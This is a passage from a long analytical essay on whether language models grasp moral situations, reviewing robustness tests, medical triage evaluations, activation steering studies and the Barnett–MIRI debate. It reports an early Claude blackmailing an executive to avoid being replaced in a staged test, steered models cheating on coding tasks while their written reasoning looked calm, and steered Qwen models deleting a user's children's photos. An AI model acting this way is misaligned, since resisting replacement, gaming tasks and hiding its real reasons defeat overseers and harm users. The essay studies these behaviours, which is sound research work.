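A model that wrote the same vague list about every vignette would look perfectly stable, as the researchers acknowledge, but the floor largely accounts for this extreme case. If a model always answered "autonomy, honesty and possible harm", its lists about unrelated vignettes would also match, and its floor would rise to meet its score. The models scored above their floors, which shows that they were responding to the particular vignette.

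Two lists could match and both leave out the man's foot. The researchers rely on earlier studies, including the one that compared models with people on published vignettes, to show that models do well on plain vignettes. Those studies mostly tested older models and mostly measured raters' preferences, so they don't show that the eight models' original lists were correct.

The average could also hide the loss of one vital feature. Suppose a model lists ten features of Marta's situation, and noise makes it drop the injured foot but keep the other nine. If each of the nine has a match of 0.87, and the closest remaining match for the foot is 0.65, the similarity is:

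(9 × 0.87 + 0.65) / 10 = 0.85

Nine harmless matches almost completely hide the loss of the only feature that makes the situation urgent. The similarity would be 0.87 when measured from the noisy list to the plain one, because all nine remaining features still have a match. The researchers measured in both directions, but even the lower of the two figures is close to Claude Opus 4.6's average.

The score can't show whether Claude Opus 4.6 dropped anything important. It would help to know how similar a model's two lists are when it answers the same plain vignette twice. If that figure were also about 0.85, the noise would have made no measurable difference. The researchers also ran a very small model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, whose scores fell to the floor or below it in several conditions. This shows that the measure can detect a collapse, but a single missing feature is much harder to detect.

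The number of features a model listed also showed a statistically significant change in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and noise. With 1,000 vignettes, even a tiny change can be statistically significant, and a model may have split one feature into two. But the researchers accept that some of these changes could reflect moral differences that their measure misses.

### What the noise left in place

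The bigger limitation is that the vignettes still flagged the moral issue. The researchers had favoured vignettes with the clearest moral vocabulary, and they told GPT-5.4 not to change the existing wording when it added details. In one vignette, the Patel family meets every New Year to divide up the care of elderly relatives. Anika wants to pay an agency instead, and she feels the ritual pressures the same women into unpaid work. The vignette ends by saying she must decide whether respecting family structures is "an obligation in itself" or whether loyalty can mean changing inherited roles.

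The noisy version adds the clock, the sound of cups and a spoon tapping a glass, but it keeps that last sentence, and a model can learn what the dilemma is about from that sentence alone. The other two kinds of noise are even easier to ignore, because the prompt asks about "the following story" after the noise has ended.

MORPH-1K therefore removes one kind of flagging by including irrelevant details, but it keeps the loaded language and the explicit dilemma. The earlier experiment also removed loaded language, which may be why its results were worse. Newer models may also be better at noticing what matters. Running the eight models on Ethan's visit and the other eleven unflagged stories would help separate these explanations.

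The noisy version of the Patel vignette also says that Anika works as a nurse. This detail was meant to be irrelevant, but it might well matter in an argument about caring for elderly relatives. Her family may expect more of her because of her job, or she may know better than they do what the care involves. Two experts checked the added details in 30 vignettes and agreed almost completely that they were irrelevant. Still, a model that mentioned Anika's job would score lower on similarity, even though a thoughtful reader might mention it too.

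### Messages that imply suicidal risk

Some descriptions contain a danger without naming it, and someone may die if a model misses it. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) tested how models respond to messages a therapy client might send. They wrote two messages for each of five symptoms: suicidal thoughts, delusions, hallucinations, mania, and obsessions and compulsions. When a message implied suicidal risk, a reply counted as appropriate only if the model recognised what the request might mean instead of simply answering it.

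The models' replies to these messages were appropriate about 80% of the time. Sixteen human therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, but that covers all five symptoms, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. GPT-4o and the Llama 3.1 models scored below 80% across all the symptoms. Commercial therapy chatbots responded appropriately only about 50% of the time, although each received just ten messages.

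These failures are more worrying because Moore and colleagues had given the models a summary of professional guidance, including an instruction not to enable suicidal thinking. The summary greatly improved their replies overall, which suggests that the models had some relevant knowledge they didn't reliably use unless prompted to. An ordinary user's message wouldn't include such guidance.

An inappropriate reply doesn't always mean the model missed the risk. In one case, GPT-4o suggested contacting a mental health professional and then supplied the requested information anyway. It may have recognised the danger and failed to act on it. Or it may have responded only to the explicit signs of distress, since advice to seek support suits almost anyone who is upset.

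The models did worst with delusions, where GPT-4o and the largest Llama model replied appropriately about 45% of the time. These results are weaker evidence about noticing, because the client states the false belief openly and the model's mistake is to go along with it.

Moore and colleagues varied how much of a real therapy transcript came before each message, but they used only two messages per symptom. They acknowledge that a message might not follow naturally from the transcript before it. The models they tested date from 2024 and earlier, so the 80% isn't a reliable estimate for current systems.

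### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

Medical triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, also depends on recognising danger that the patient may have missed. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. A month later, *Nature Medicine* published a test of it by Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the researchers wrote 60 patient scenarios, and three physicians decided how urgent each one was. The researchers presented each scenario in 16 versions, varying details such as the patient's race and whether someone played down the symptoms.

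ChatGPT Health handled textbook emergencies such as strokes well, but in more than half of the cases that physicians classed as emergencies, it recommended care that was not urgent enough. In one asthma case, it identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting.

A description can do the opposite of flagging what matters if someone in it, such as a relative, plays down the important symptoms. Epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that this shifted the advice towards less urgent care, with an odds ratio of 11.7. If the chance of less urgent advice were normally 10%, that ratio would raise it to about 57%. A relative's opinion can be useful evidence, so some shift may be reasonable, but one this large could be dangerous when the relative is wrong.

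The test also covered messages about self-harm. ChatGPT Health is supposed to direct people at high risk to a crisis line, but Mount Sinai reports that the alerts appeared more reliably in lower-risk scenarios than when users described specific plans. A failure to flag the danger in the message can't explain this, since describing a plan makes the danger more explicit. The alerts may come from a separate filter, in which case they provide little evidence of what the underlying model recognised.

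### How much of the failure came from the answer format

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, dispute what the headline figure for emergencies means. The original test required the chatbot to answer with one of four letters, from A for monitoring at home to D for going to the emergency department immediately. It told the chatbot to choose even if it would normally ask a question.

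Only four of the 60 scenarios had D as their sole correct answer. Two described an asthma attack and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Each condition appeared once with measurements, such as blood results, and once with symptoms alone. Each scenario had 16 versions, which made 64 answers in total, and 33 of them (51.6%) were too low. Of those 33, 28 were for the asthma scenarios.

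Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the 60 scenarios to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They didn't test ChatGPT Health itself. For the four emergencies, the share of answers scored as not urgent enough depended heavily on the format:

| Question | Answer | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording with all its instructions | Letter, with an explanation | 17% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Prose | 35% |
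| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Prose | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter only | 21% |

In the patient-style prose condition, every answer that fell short was scored as C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the advice was often more urgent than that. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically named the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, be seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or unavailable. The scoring had no category for such a plan.

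An earlier version of the paper, based on the researchers' own scenarios, had argued that models perform better in natural conversation. On one asthma case, three models chose the letter for emergency care at most 24% of the time but always recommended emergency care when answering in prose. In the new results for the original 60 scenarios, accuracy was slightly lower with patient-style prose (78.7%) than with the original format (81.8%), and the researchers withdrew the general claim. They also concede that they can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how it was scored, because each format produced a new answer.

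Their results weaken the case that models fail to notice emergencies. In these examples the models usually identified what was wrong, and the dispute is about how urgent it was, which doctors disagree about too. The physician on the team, who audited a small sample of answers, didn't accept that the asthma case had to be an immediate emergency.

The difference between scenarios with and without measurements bears more directly on flagging. In the original format, the six models were right 86.7% of the time when a scenario included measurements and 76.9% of the time when it gave only symptoms and history. The blood results for ketoacidosis were even explicitly labelled "HIGH" and "LOW". However, removing the measurements also removes evidence, and the original test kept the same correct answer, so some of the lower accuracy may be reasonable uncertainty.

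### Asking for what is missing

A reader who understands Marta's situation should notice that the vignette leaves out whether anyone has called an ambulance. Kilov and colleagues call ClarifyDelphi, which Valentina Pyatkin and colleagues developed in 2023, a notable exception to the general neglect of this ability. ClarifyDelphi generates questions about social and moral situations, and its training rewards questions whose possible answers would lead to different verdicts. "Has anyone called an ambulance?" should therefore get a higher reward than "What colour is her raincoat?"

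Models did comparatively well at identifying useful further information in the experiments by Kilov and colleagues. Four of the six beat the human answers on the published vignettes, each winning about 54% or 55% of comparisons. Gemini 1.5 Flash also had an advantage on the new vignettes, though it was worse than people at picking out what mattered. But the prompt asked what other information might be relevant, so the models didn't have to realise for themselves that anything was missing.

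The triage experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues shows what models do without that request. When they answered the patient-style messages in prose, 60% of their replies included advice to seek more urgent care that depended on information the patient hadn't given, such as a glucose reading. About 37% asked the patient at least one direct question, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash. These counts come from keyword searches, which don't measure whether the questions were good.

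In a test with a single message, the patient cannot reply to the model. Ranji, in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, argues that the real test of such systems is how they perform in actual triage, where he thinks human clinicians currently do better. An easier step, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, is to script the patient's answers in advance. Testers could then give the same model two patients who send identical opening messages but report different glucose readings when asked. If the model asks both for a reading and then gives them the same advice, it is not using the reading to decide what to advise.

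## What a model's internal activity shows

All the tests so far judge a model by what it writes, so they don't solve the facsimile problem. To get around it, researchers have begun to examine activations, the numbers a model computes while processing text.

### Finding and changing a direction

A language model turns each word, or piece of a word, into a list of thousands of numbers and revises the list in dozens of stages, called layers. Because a single number usually doesn't represent a concept such as injury, researchers look for a direction, a combination of the numbers that tends to be higher when a text involves the concept.

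The simplest way to find one is to collect texts that involve the concept and similar texts that don't, record the activations at the same layer, and subtract one average from the other:

direction = (average with the concept) − (average without it)

Suppose a tiny model used only three numbers. They average (5, 2, 6) on texts about injuries and (2, 2, 2) on other texts, so the direction is (3, 0, 4), and its length is √(3² + 0² + 4²) = 5. To read the concept's strength in a new text, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction, add up the results and divide by the length:

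| Text | Activations | Strength of "injury" |
|---|---|---|
| Average text about an injury | (5, 2, 6) | (15 + 0 + 24) / 5 = 7.8 |
| Average other text | (2, 2, 2) | (6 + 0 + 8) / 5 = 2.8 |
| Marta's walk, with the sideways foot | (4, 7, 5) | (12 + 0 + 20) / 5 = 6.4 |
| Marta's walk, with a pebble in the man's shoe | (3, 7, 2) | (9 + 0 + 8) / 5 = 3.4 |

This model represents the sideways foot much as it represents other injuries, although the vignette never mentions an injury. The 7 could be related to street scenes, but it doesn't affect the reading because the direction has a zero in that position.

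A high reading shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. You can estimate a car's speed from the noise of its engine, but playing a recording of a louder engine won't make the car go faster. Researchers test whether the model uses the information by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 0, 4) to the pebble version gives (6, 7, 6) and raises the strength of "injury" from 3.4 to 8.4. If the model now answers that Marta should have stopped, the direction can affect its verdict. Any large change to the activations might alter a model's answers, though, so careful experiments also try changes of the same size in random directions.

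Steering can distinguish internal representations that a model's outputs alone may not. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that three small chat models represented whether a request was harmful separately from whether to refuse it. Steering towards harmfulness could make a model judge a harmless request harmful, while steering towards refusal generally did not change its judgement of harmfulness.

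The subtraction also picks up anything else that differs between the two sets of texts. If the injury texts mention hospitals and the others don't, the direction will partly represent hospitals. Because the model represents each word with thousands of numbers, some direction will separate almost any two small sets of texts by chance. Researchers therefore check a direction on texts they didn't use to find it.

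### Emotion concepts in Claude

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes the best-known study of this kind. The researchers listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "afraid" and "brooding", and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories in which a character felt each emotion. They then ran the stories back through the model and found a direction in its internal activity for each emotion. When the model processed a large collection of other documents, activity along each direction was strongest in passages that clearly involved the corresponding emotion.

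Claude was instructed not to name the emotion or use direct synonyms, so the directions couldn't simply stand for the emotion words. But a story about grief will probably still mention funerals and empty chairs. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) tested how much could be inferred from such vocabulary without a language model. He used word vectors, which give each word a fixed list of numbers based on the words that tend to appear near it, and represented a story by the average of its words' vectors. This method ignores word order and context, so "sharp" has the same numbers in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit".

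Anthropic hadn't released its stories, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that a smaller model had written from the same instructions. Using the averages, he could identify the right emotion in stories about new topics between 41% and 51% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. On comments written by people, the method worked about equally well after he removed every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym. Being able to read an emotion from Claude's activations is therefore weak evidence that Claude has understood anything about the situation.

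### The painkiller test

The results of another Anthropic experiment are much harder to explain by vocabulary, because only a number changed between prompts. In each prompt, a user tells Claude that they have taken a certain dose of Tylenol (paracetamol) and asks for advice. The researchers varied the dose, up to a life-threatening amount, and measured the strength of the emotion directions immediately before Claude's reply. As the dose rose, the "afraid" direction grew steadily stronger and the "calm" direction weakened.

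The messages differ only in the dose, so an alarming phrase can't explain why Claude reacted to them differently. The same number could be a price or a page number, and it indicates danger here only in combination with the name of the drug and the fact that somebody has swallowed it. Claude also couldn't have been reacting to alarming words of its own, because it hadn't written any yet. Barenholtz accepts that averaged word vectors can't test scenarios like this one, and he thinks such scenarios and the steering experiments are most likely to provide evidence about the model itself.

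The steady rise suggests that Claude represents how dangerous the dose is, which is close to judging how much something matters. Most tests neglect this ability. A verdict test, for example, might establish only that Claude can tell a safe dose from a dangerous one.

A sceptic can still call this a learned association. Accounts of overdoses often mention large amounts and frightened people, so Claude may have learned to connect a large number next to a painkiller's name with fear. Learning from text doesn't by itself rule out understanding, since a pharmacist also learned the safe dose by reading it. But the pharmacist knows which other facts affect the danger, and would be less worried if the user had taken the same total over a fortnight. If a model had merely connected large numbers with fear, its fear-related activity would be just as strong in both cases. Testers could check this by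 keeping the number fixed and changing a fact about how the user took the drug.

It is also unclear whose fear the direction represents. Anthropic says that these directions mainly track the emotion most relevant to what the model is writing or about to write. When Claude writes a story, they track the character's emotion, and afterwards they may return to tracking Claude's. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) adds that Claude has separate representations for the current speaker's emotion and the other speaker's, and that the current-speaker representations overlap with directions taken from stories about third parties. So the "afraid" direction may reflect that Claude is preparing a worried reply. But to make the reply more worried as the dose rises, Claude would still have to register that the higher dose is more dangerous.

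In another example, a user asked for help increasing the time that young people on low incomes spent with a product, and mentioned their "high-spending behavior". The "angry" direction was active throughout Claude's reasoning before it replied. The user presented the plan as ordinary business, so Claude seems to have recognised the exploitation without being told. But this is a single case that Anthropic chose to illustrate its findings, and "high-spending" beside "lower-income" may be enough of a clue.

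### Whether the emotion directions affect what Claude does

The painkiller test only measures how active the directions are. To find out whether they influence Claude's choices, Anthropic had it choose between pairs of activities drawn from a set of 64, ranging from being trusted with something important to helping someone defraud elderly people of their savings. Claude tended to prefer the activities that activated directions for pleasant emotions. Steering with one of those directions while Claude read an option made it more likely to prefer that option.

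The researchers also tested steering on an early version of Claude in a staged crisis. Acting as a company's email assistant, the model learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that steering towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised this rate to 72%, and steering the other way reduced it to zero. The version that Anthropic released rarely blackmails anyone.

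Stronger emotion didn't always produce more blackmail. A moderate amount of "anger" increased it, but a large amount led Claude to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" direction also increased blackmail, as if Claude had become less hesitant. These results are hard to explain if steering merely scrambles the model's output, because each change in behavior resembles how the same change in emotion might affect a person.

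In a set of programming tasks that Claude couldn't complete honestly, steering its internal activity towards "desperate" made it cheat more often. In some cases its written reasoning stayed calm and methodical. This is a problem for tests that grade a model's written reasoning, such as MoReBench, because the answer can depend partly on something the text doesn't reveal. It also supports the suspicion that a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that led to its answer.

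These are strong results about influence, but they come from one company's study of its own model. Claude's activations aren't public, so outside researchers can't simply repeat the experiments on it. But they can use similar methods on open models, whose weights anyone can download.

### A direction for pain

The largest relevant study of this kind is *The Pain Axis* (Tagliabue, Dung and Berg, 2026). They released it in September 2026 and have since revised it twice, partly in response to other people's checks. They looked for a direction for pain in 25 open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi families. Pain here includes physical pain, grief, humiliation, being forced to act against one's values, and repeated failure.

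The main set had 200 sentences. Half were about pain, such as "The knife slices into my finger". The rest described fear ("The footsteps behind me get closer"), other negative emotions, bad events, harmless bodily sensations or nothing in particular. Every sentence ended with "I feel:". The researchers subtracted the model's average internal activity on the sentences without pain from its average on the sentences about pain, then removed the patterns that varied most among the sentences without pain.

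The researchers tested the resulting direction on sentences they had held back. When one painful and one painless sentence were picked at random, the painful one scored higher between 91% and 100% of the time across the 25 models, compared with 50% by chance. Sentences about painless injuries, such as those of someone who had gone numb, scored lower than painful sentences but higher than other painless ones, so the direction responds partly to injury.

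Barenholtz found that averaged word vectors could do much of this too, ranking the painful sentence higher 85% to 88% of the time. The vectors did worse at distinguishing pain from intense pleasure, getting 66% to 71% of those pairs right. As with emotions, being able to read pain from the activations shows less than it first appears to.

The pain direction also looks distinct from fear partly because of how the researchers found it. They subtracted sentences about fear and negative emotion, which removes much of what pain shares with them. The resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with fear and 0.21 with negative emotion, where 0 means unrelated. When they instead compared every kind of sentence with neutral ones, the similarities rose to 0.58 and 0.77. Pain, fear and other unpleasant states therefore have a lot in common in these models, and the "pain axis" is what remains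 after subtracting most of it.

### Harm to the model and harm to the user

A more surprising result came from 420 short conversations. In some, the user insulted the model, rejected its work or manipulated it. In others, the user was grieving, injured or in crisis. The rest were neutral. Tagliabue and colleagues read the directions where the model was about to reply. These are the averages across the models, in standard deviations above or below the average conversation:

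| Conversation | Pain | Fear | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user mistreats the model | +0.43 | +0.16 | +0.23 |
| The user is suffering | −0.60 | +0.38 | +0.29 |
| Neutral | −0.35 | −0.74 | −0.79 |

The pain direction was weaker when the user was suffering than when nothing was wrong. It was weakest, at −1.43, when the user had physical pain, such as from a broken arm or a kidney stone. The fear and negative emotion directions became stronger, so the models did respond to the user's trouble.

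The two kinds of conversation differ in content, such as gaslighting versus a kidney stone, as well as in who suffers. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore rewrote 60 of the hostile conversations so that users aimed the abuse at themselves, changing "You're an idiot" to "I'm an idiot". Changing the target reduced the pain direction's rise over the neutral conversations by about half, while fear and negative emotion changed much less. Averaged word vectors didn't reproduce the gap between mistreatment of the model and suffering by the user, which was 1.03 in the language models but ranged from −0.44 to 0.30 in four sets of word vectors.

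However, the direction may represent the position of whoever speaks next, rather than the model's own pain. A model would then have it for the same reason that a novelist keeps track of which character has just been insulted. The gap between the two kinds of conversation remained when the researchers swapped the roles, so that the assistant was abusive and the user was about to reply. It also remained when they told the model that it was Marie Curie or a talking teapot.

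### The button experiment

When the researchers steered the models towards pain, the models expressed distress even in response to neutral sentences. One model followed a sentence about the measurements of a room by saying that it felt trapped and unable to breathe. With stronger steering, models called themselves worthless or failures, and with even stronger steering, they repeated themselves or produced nonsense. The models hardly ever mentioned bodies.

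Three Qwen 2.5 models then chose between two buttons during a conversation. The released versions tended to say that an AI doesn't feel pain instead of choosing, and the largest pressed a button in only about one trial in ten. Tagliabue and colleagues therefore gave all three models extra training to remove this habit, using 1,684 examples that didn't mention buttons or pain. They warn that the absolute rates from the experiment may not apply to the released versions.

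The main results are for the middle-sized model, with 32 billion stored numbers. They show how often it chose the harmful option under each kind of steering:

| Choice | None | Random | Fear | Sadness | Pain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the user's photos, or do nothing | 0% | 13% | 3% | 59% | 75% |
| Delete the user's photos, or turn on a lamp | 0% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 83% |
| Delete the user's photos, or delete their spam | 0% | 19% | 16% | 61% | 94% |
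| Delete its own stored numbers, or turn on a lamp | 1% | 15% | 15% | 36% | 88% |
| Send a false answer, or an accurate one | 0% | 2% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

The photos were of the user's children. When the alternative was to do nothing, steering the largest model towards pain raised the rate at which it chose to delete them from 0% to 51%.

The researchers tested whether the model harmed others to relieve its own pain and found no sign that it did. Some buttons were described as relieving the model's pain, but this didn't make it more likely to choose harmful ones. When relief had no downside, the steered model chose it 56% of the time, compared with 86% without steering. Independent researchers who replicated the experiment also concluded that the models weren't seeking relief.

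The choices also don't show that the steered model wanted to cause harm. The researchers asked it which button would be better to press and, separately, which would be worse. Without steering, it always named the harmless button as better and the harmful one as worse. When steered towards pain, it named the harmful button in answer to both questions on 52% of prompts, so the steering seems to have pushed it towards the harmful button whichever question it was asked.

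General confusion doesn't explain the middle-sized model's choices. Steering left its score on factual questions almost unchanged, at 138 out of 200 compared with 137, and it answered 99.6% of simple two-option questions correctly. The largest model got only 76.5% of those right, so confusion may explain some of its choices. The middle-sized model must still have distinguished the children's photos from the spam, because it chose to delete the photos 94% of the time. It kept the information about which loss was worse, but that no longer led to a sensible choice.

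The researchers note several caveats that limit what we can infer about models in ordinary use. The effect depends on a narrow range of steering strength. At half the strength, most choices stayed close to normal, and at one and a half times the strength, they depended on which button came first. All three models belong to one family. When users mistreated the middle-sized model in conversation, which activates the pain direction without steering, it never chose to delete the photos in 560 trials.

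The researchers also removed the pain direction, which didn't change how 24 of the 25 models responded to hostile users. The models hadn't shown distress to begin with, so there was little for the removal to change. Still, the experiments show only that adding a lot of this direction can disrupt a model's choices, not that the model normally relies on it.

### What the main views make of the results

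On a generous reading, the painkiller test shows what we should expect to find inside a model with a working grasp of the situation. Claude combines several facts into a representation that grows stronger as the danger increases, and representations of the same kind affect what it does. A model that relied on stock phrases would not obviously need such a representation.

This evidence is limited because the reading and the steering come from different situations. Haas and colleagues require that the morally relevant considerations produce the answer. To test that, researchers would have to weaken the representation of danger in the painkiller message and see whether Claude stops telling the user to get help, while its answers about other things stay the same. In Marta's case, they could find the activations that represent the man's injury and replace them with those from the pebble version.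 If the model then said that she could walk on, and replacing the activations for the green raincoat made no difference, that would be good evidence that the injury was producing the verdict.

Sceptics can treat all of these directions as associations learned from text. Barenholtz is slightly more cautious, saying that models do better than word vectors on several tests and that the difference could come from richer associations or from something of another kind. His results are a good reason to give little weight to studies that show only that a concept can be read from a model's activity. They are weaker evidence against the painkiller test. If an association can depend on the drug, the dose and whether somebody took it, and can then influence a choice, a sceptic has to explain what knowledge would add to it.

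The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross think that Anthropic found learned representations of emotion concepts, not emotions. They argue that fear in people narrows attention, speeds up decisions and prepares the body to act, whereas Claude's directions only alter what it writes. They also note that brain research hasn't found a consistent pattern of activity for each human emotion, so a single stable direction for fear looks more like the meaning of a word than a state of fear. Their claim that nothing in Claude narrows attention rests mainly on its computation having a fixed structure. But a fixed structure can give more weight to some parts of a text than to others, and researchers could measure whether the "afraid" direction changes those weights.

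Even if they are right that Claude is not in anything like a state of fear, this does little to weaken the claim that Claude understands. Seeing why an overdose matters requires the concept of danger, and they accept that Claude has learned to represent concepts of this kind.

Neither study claims to have found feeling, which is the important point for those who think that understanding suffering requires it. Anthropic says that its results don't tell us whether models feel anything, and Tagliabue and colleagues say that they haven't shown their pain axis to be conscious. They also say that steering may make a model play a character who is in pain, or that the axis may represent only the concept of pain.

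The conversations in which users described their suffering make it harder to argue that these models feel sympathy. Véliz thinks that people understand another's pain partly through their own. If models did something similar, the pain direction should have become stronger when a user described a broken arm, but it fell to its lowest level. The models seem to register other people's suffering without using whatever represents pain in their own position. Véliz could say that this is what is wrong with them, though a defender could reply that they recognise that someone is hurt in another way, as the patients who had never felt pain did when they rated written descriptions.

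## Whether models that recognise harm act on it

A fourth view of the test results holds that any language model can know an act is harmful and still do it. On this view, models understand what harm is and can recognise it in unfamiliar cases, but that alone tells us little about how they will behave. The Qwen model that researchers steered towards pain deleted the children's photos even though it could still tell them from the spam, but it took artificial interference to produce this behaviour. Psychopaths who know that an act is wrong and do it anyway may be a human example.

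People who hold this view can accept nearly everything Lazar says about models' grasp of ethics. They just don't find it reassuring.

### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

The best-known dispute about this began with Matthew Barnett's blog post *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). Barnett addressed it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long argued that advanced AI will be very hard to make safe.

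Some of MIRI's older writing is about wishes and instructions that leave out something the person cares about. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone whose mother is trapped in a building wishes for her to be further from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out. Soares used the example of the broom that Mickey Mouse enchants in *Fantasia*, which is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room. People value so many things that anyone who tries to write them all down will forget some.

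Let V(x) be how good an outcome x is by human standards, and U(x) the score that a machine's builders tell it to maximise. The machine then takes the action a with the highest score:

a* = argmax U(outcome of a)

The builders have to make U close to V and ensure that the machine pursues U. Barnett argued that MIRI had presented both tasks as hard, and that GPT-4 had made the first look much easier. Anyone can describe an outcome to GPT-4, ask whether it is good or bad, and get an answer nearly as sensible as an average person's.

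He thought GPT-4 showed more than knowledge of what people value, since a system could have that knowledge and lie about it or say nothing. GPT-4 states its judgements in plain words, so a programmer could in principle build them into another system as its utility function, U.

Barnett made two disclaimers that many readers missed. He wasn't saying that MIRI had expected AI systems to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cares about those values. A year later he stood by the content but regretted his careless wording. He restated the main point as a claim about behaviour, saying that language models usually do what a user meant and rarely follow an instruction to a disastrous literal conclusion.

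### What the critics replied

Yudkowsky answered in the comments on Barnett's post that he had "never since 1996" doubted that a superintelligence, a system far more capable than people, could predict what humans would approve of. He had thought it would be hard to make such a system want those things. The complexity of human values makes this harder, because more has to get into the system's preferences and more can go wrong. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would need bearings, though they were never the main problem.

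Soares agreed, and recalled predicting around late 2021 that language models would find ethical questions no harder than other questions. If he did, GPT-4's good answers shouldn't have changed his mind. But he says he made the prediction in a private conversation, so readers can't check it.

Bensinger argued that a system might gain knowledge about people without the matching motives, because training corrects false beliefs that lead to wrong predictions, but a system with the wrong goals can still predict correctly. One commenter objected that developers can reward good conduct as easily as good predictions, and can include as many examples of it as they like. Bensinger replied with the example of a system that wants to calculate as many digits of pi as possible, and believes it will calculate more of them by pursuing the goal its developers chose. It would earn the same rewards as a system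 that shares their goal, so training would have nothing to correct.

This is a different worry from the facsimile problem. The pi-calculating system could understand Marta's situation perfectly. It would condemn her for walking past the injured man, change its verdict in the pebble case and keep it when the day changed, and its answer would actually depend on the foot. It would pass the tests that Haas and colleagues want, but we still couldn't rely on it to help the man.

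Soares also argued that judgement as good as an ordinary person's isn't precise enough for a powerful system to maximise. Some invented scores show why:

| What the system could do for the man | True value | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|
| Phone an ambulance | 9 | 9 |
| Sit with him | 5 | 5 |
| Drug him so that he says he feels fine | −8 | 10 |

The system will choose the drug because the one wrong estimate is also the highest. If there were 1,000 options and only this estimate was wrong, a tester who sampled options at random would find the estimates 99.9% accurate, and the system would still choose the drug.

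The argument assumes a system that searches widely enough to find the rare mistake and is powerful enough to act on it. A chatbot choosing between a few ordinary replies is much less likely to find one. When Barnett asked for a prediction about which kinds of moral reflection models would fail at, Soares replied that a model trained only on text up to 1990 wouldn't come up with the indirect methods that AI theorists later proposed for choosing a machine's goals. He admitted that this tested the ability he meant only tangentially, which makes his view hard to check on current systems.

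The two sides mostly agree about the test results, and neither takes a good score to show that a model cares. They disagree about how the results can be used. Barnett thinks a good score gives people a source of moral judgements they can consult and perhaps build on. His critics think it shows that a model can predict what people say about right and wrong, which they had expected from any sufficiently capable system. They consider it very little evidence about what a more powerful system would pursue.

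One critic said that a program could also dial a random phone number and ask whoever answered what is good, and nobody thinks this would make a superintelligence safe. But a model built into the system would have a considerable advantage over that stranger, as another commenter argued, because it could examine every plan, while the stranger wouldn't know the details of each decision. This advantage still depends on the rest of the system acting on the model's advice.

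Barnett's critics also have to explain how they know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have any of its own, a hard question that someone put to Yudkowsky in the same thread. Vojta Kovarik, who shared MIRI's reading of the old arguments, thought that current models do care about our preferences, but perhaps not robustly. He said he would become more optimistic if developers could, without adding filters on inputs or outputs, build models that users can't trick into dropping their safeguards. This condition is useful because testers can check it.

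### Advice that doesn't match the stated view

Lazar's optimistic claim about current models covers only analytical competence, which he distinguishes from practical competence, the ability to act on moral reasons. An ethics professor who cheats on her expenses, for example, has much more analytical than practical competence.

Judgement and action can be hard to tell apart in a language model, because most of what it does is write. "Marta was wrong" is a judgement. "I'll phone an ambulance" is the start of an action if the system controls a phone, and advice falls somewhere between the two.

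Nunes and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 a standard questionnaire about their general values, then asked them to judge specific wrongs that violated those values. Each model was reasonably consistent within each set of questions, but its specific judgements often didn't match the general values it had stated. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes this result as "moral hypocrisy". That term is a little unfair, because hypocrisy means acting against what one says, and the study compared only the models' statements. A person who claims to value loyalty may also judge a particular betrayal mildly.

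In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"* (2024), Jain and colleagues asked models whether home security videos showed a crime taking place and whether to call the police. The two answers were often inconsistent. Gemini and Claude recommended calling the police for around 40% of the videos that showed no crime.

A neighbour might sensibly call the police before any crime has happened, for example if a stranger is trying car doors. Jain and colleagues doubt that residents would call nearly this often, but they didn't test any residents. They also say they didn't fully examine what the models understood about the videos, so some of the mismatch could come from models misidentifying what the videos showed. The models are now more than two years old.

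### Refusing to help with unjust rules

*Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026), a larger and more recent study, looked at moral judgement and conduct in the same reply. It used 1,290 requests for help with breaking a rule. In some, the rule was fair and a good adviser would refuse. In the rest, the rule didn't deserve obedience because whoever made it had no right to, the rule itself was indefensible, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. One user, for example, was a journalist working under an authoritarian government's censorship.

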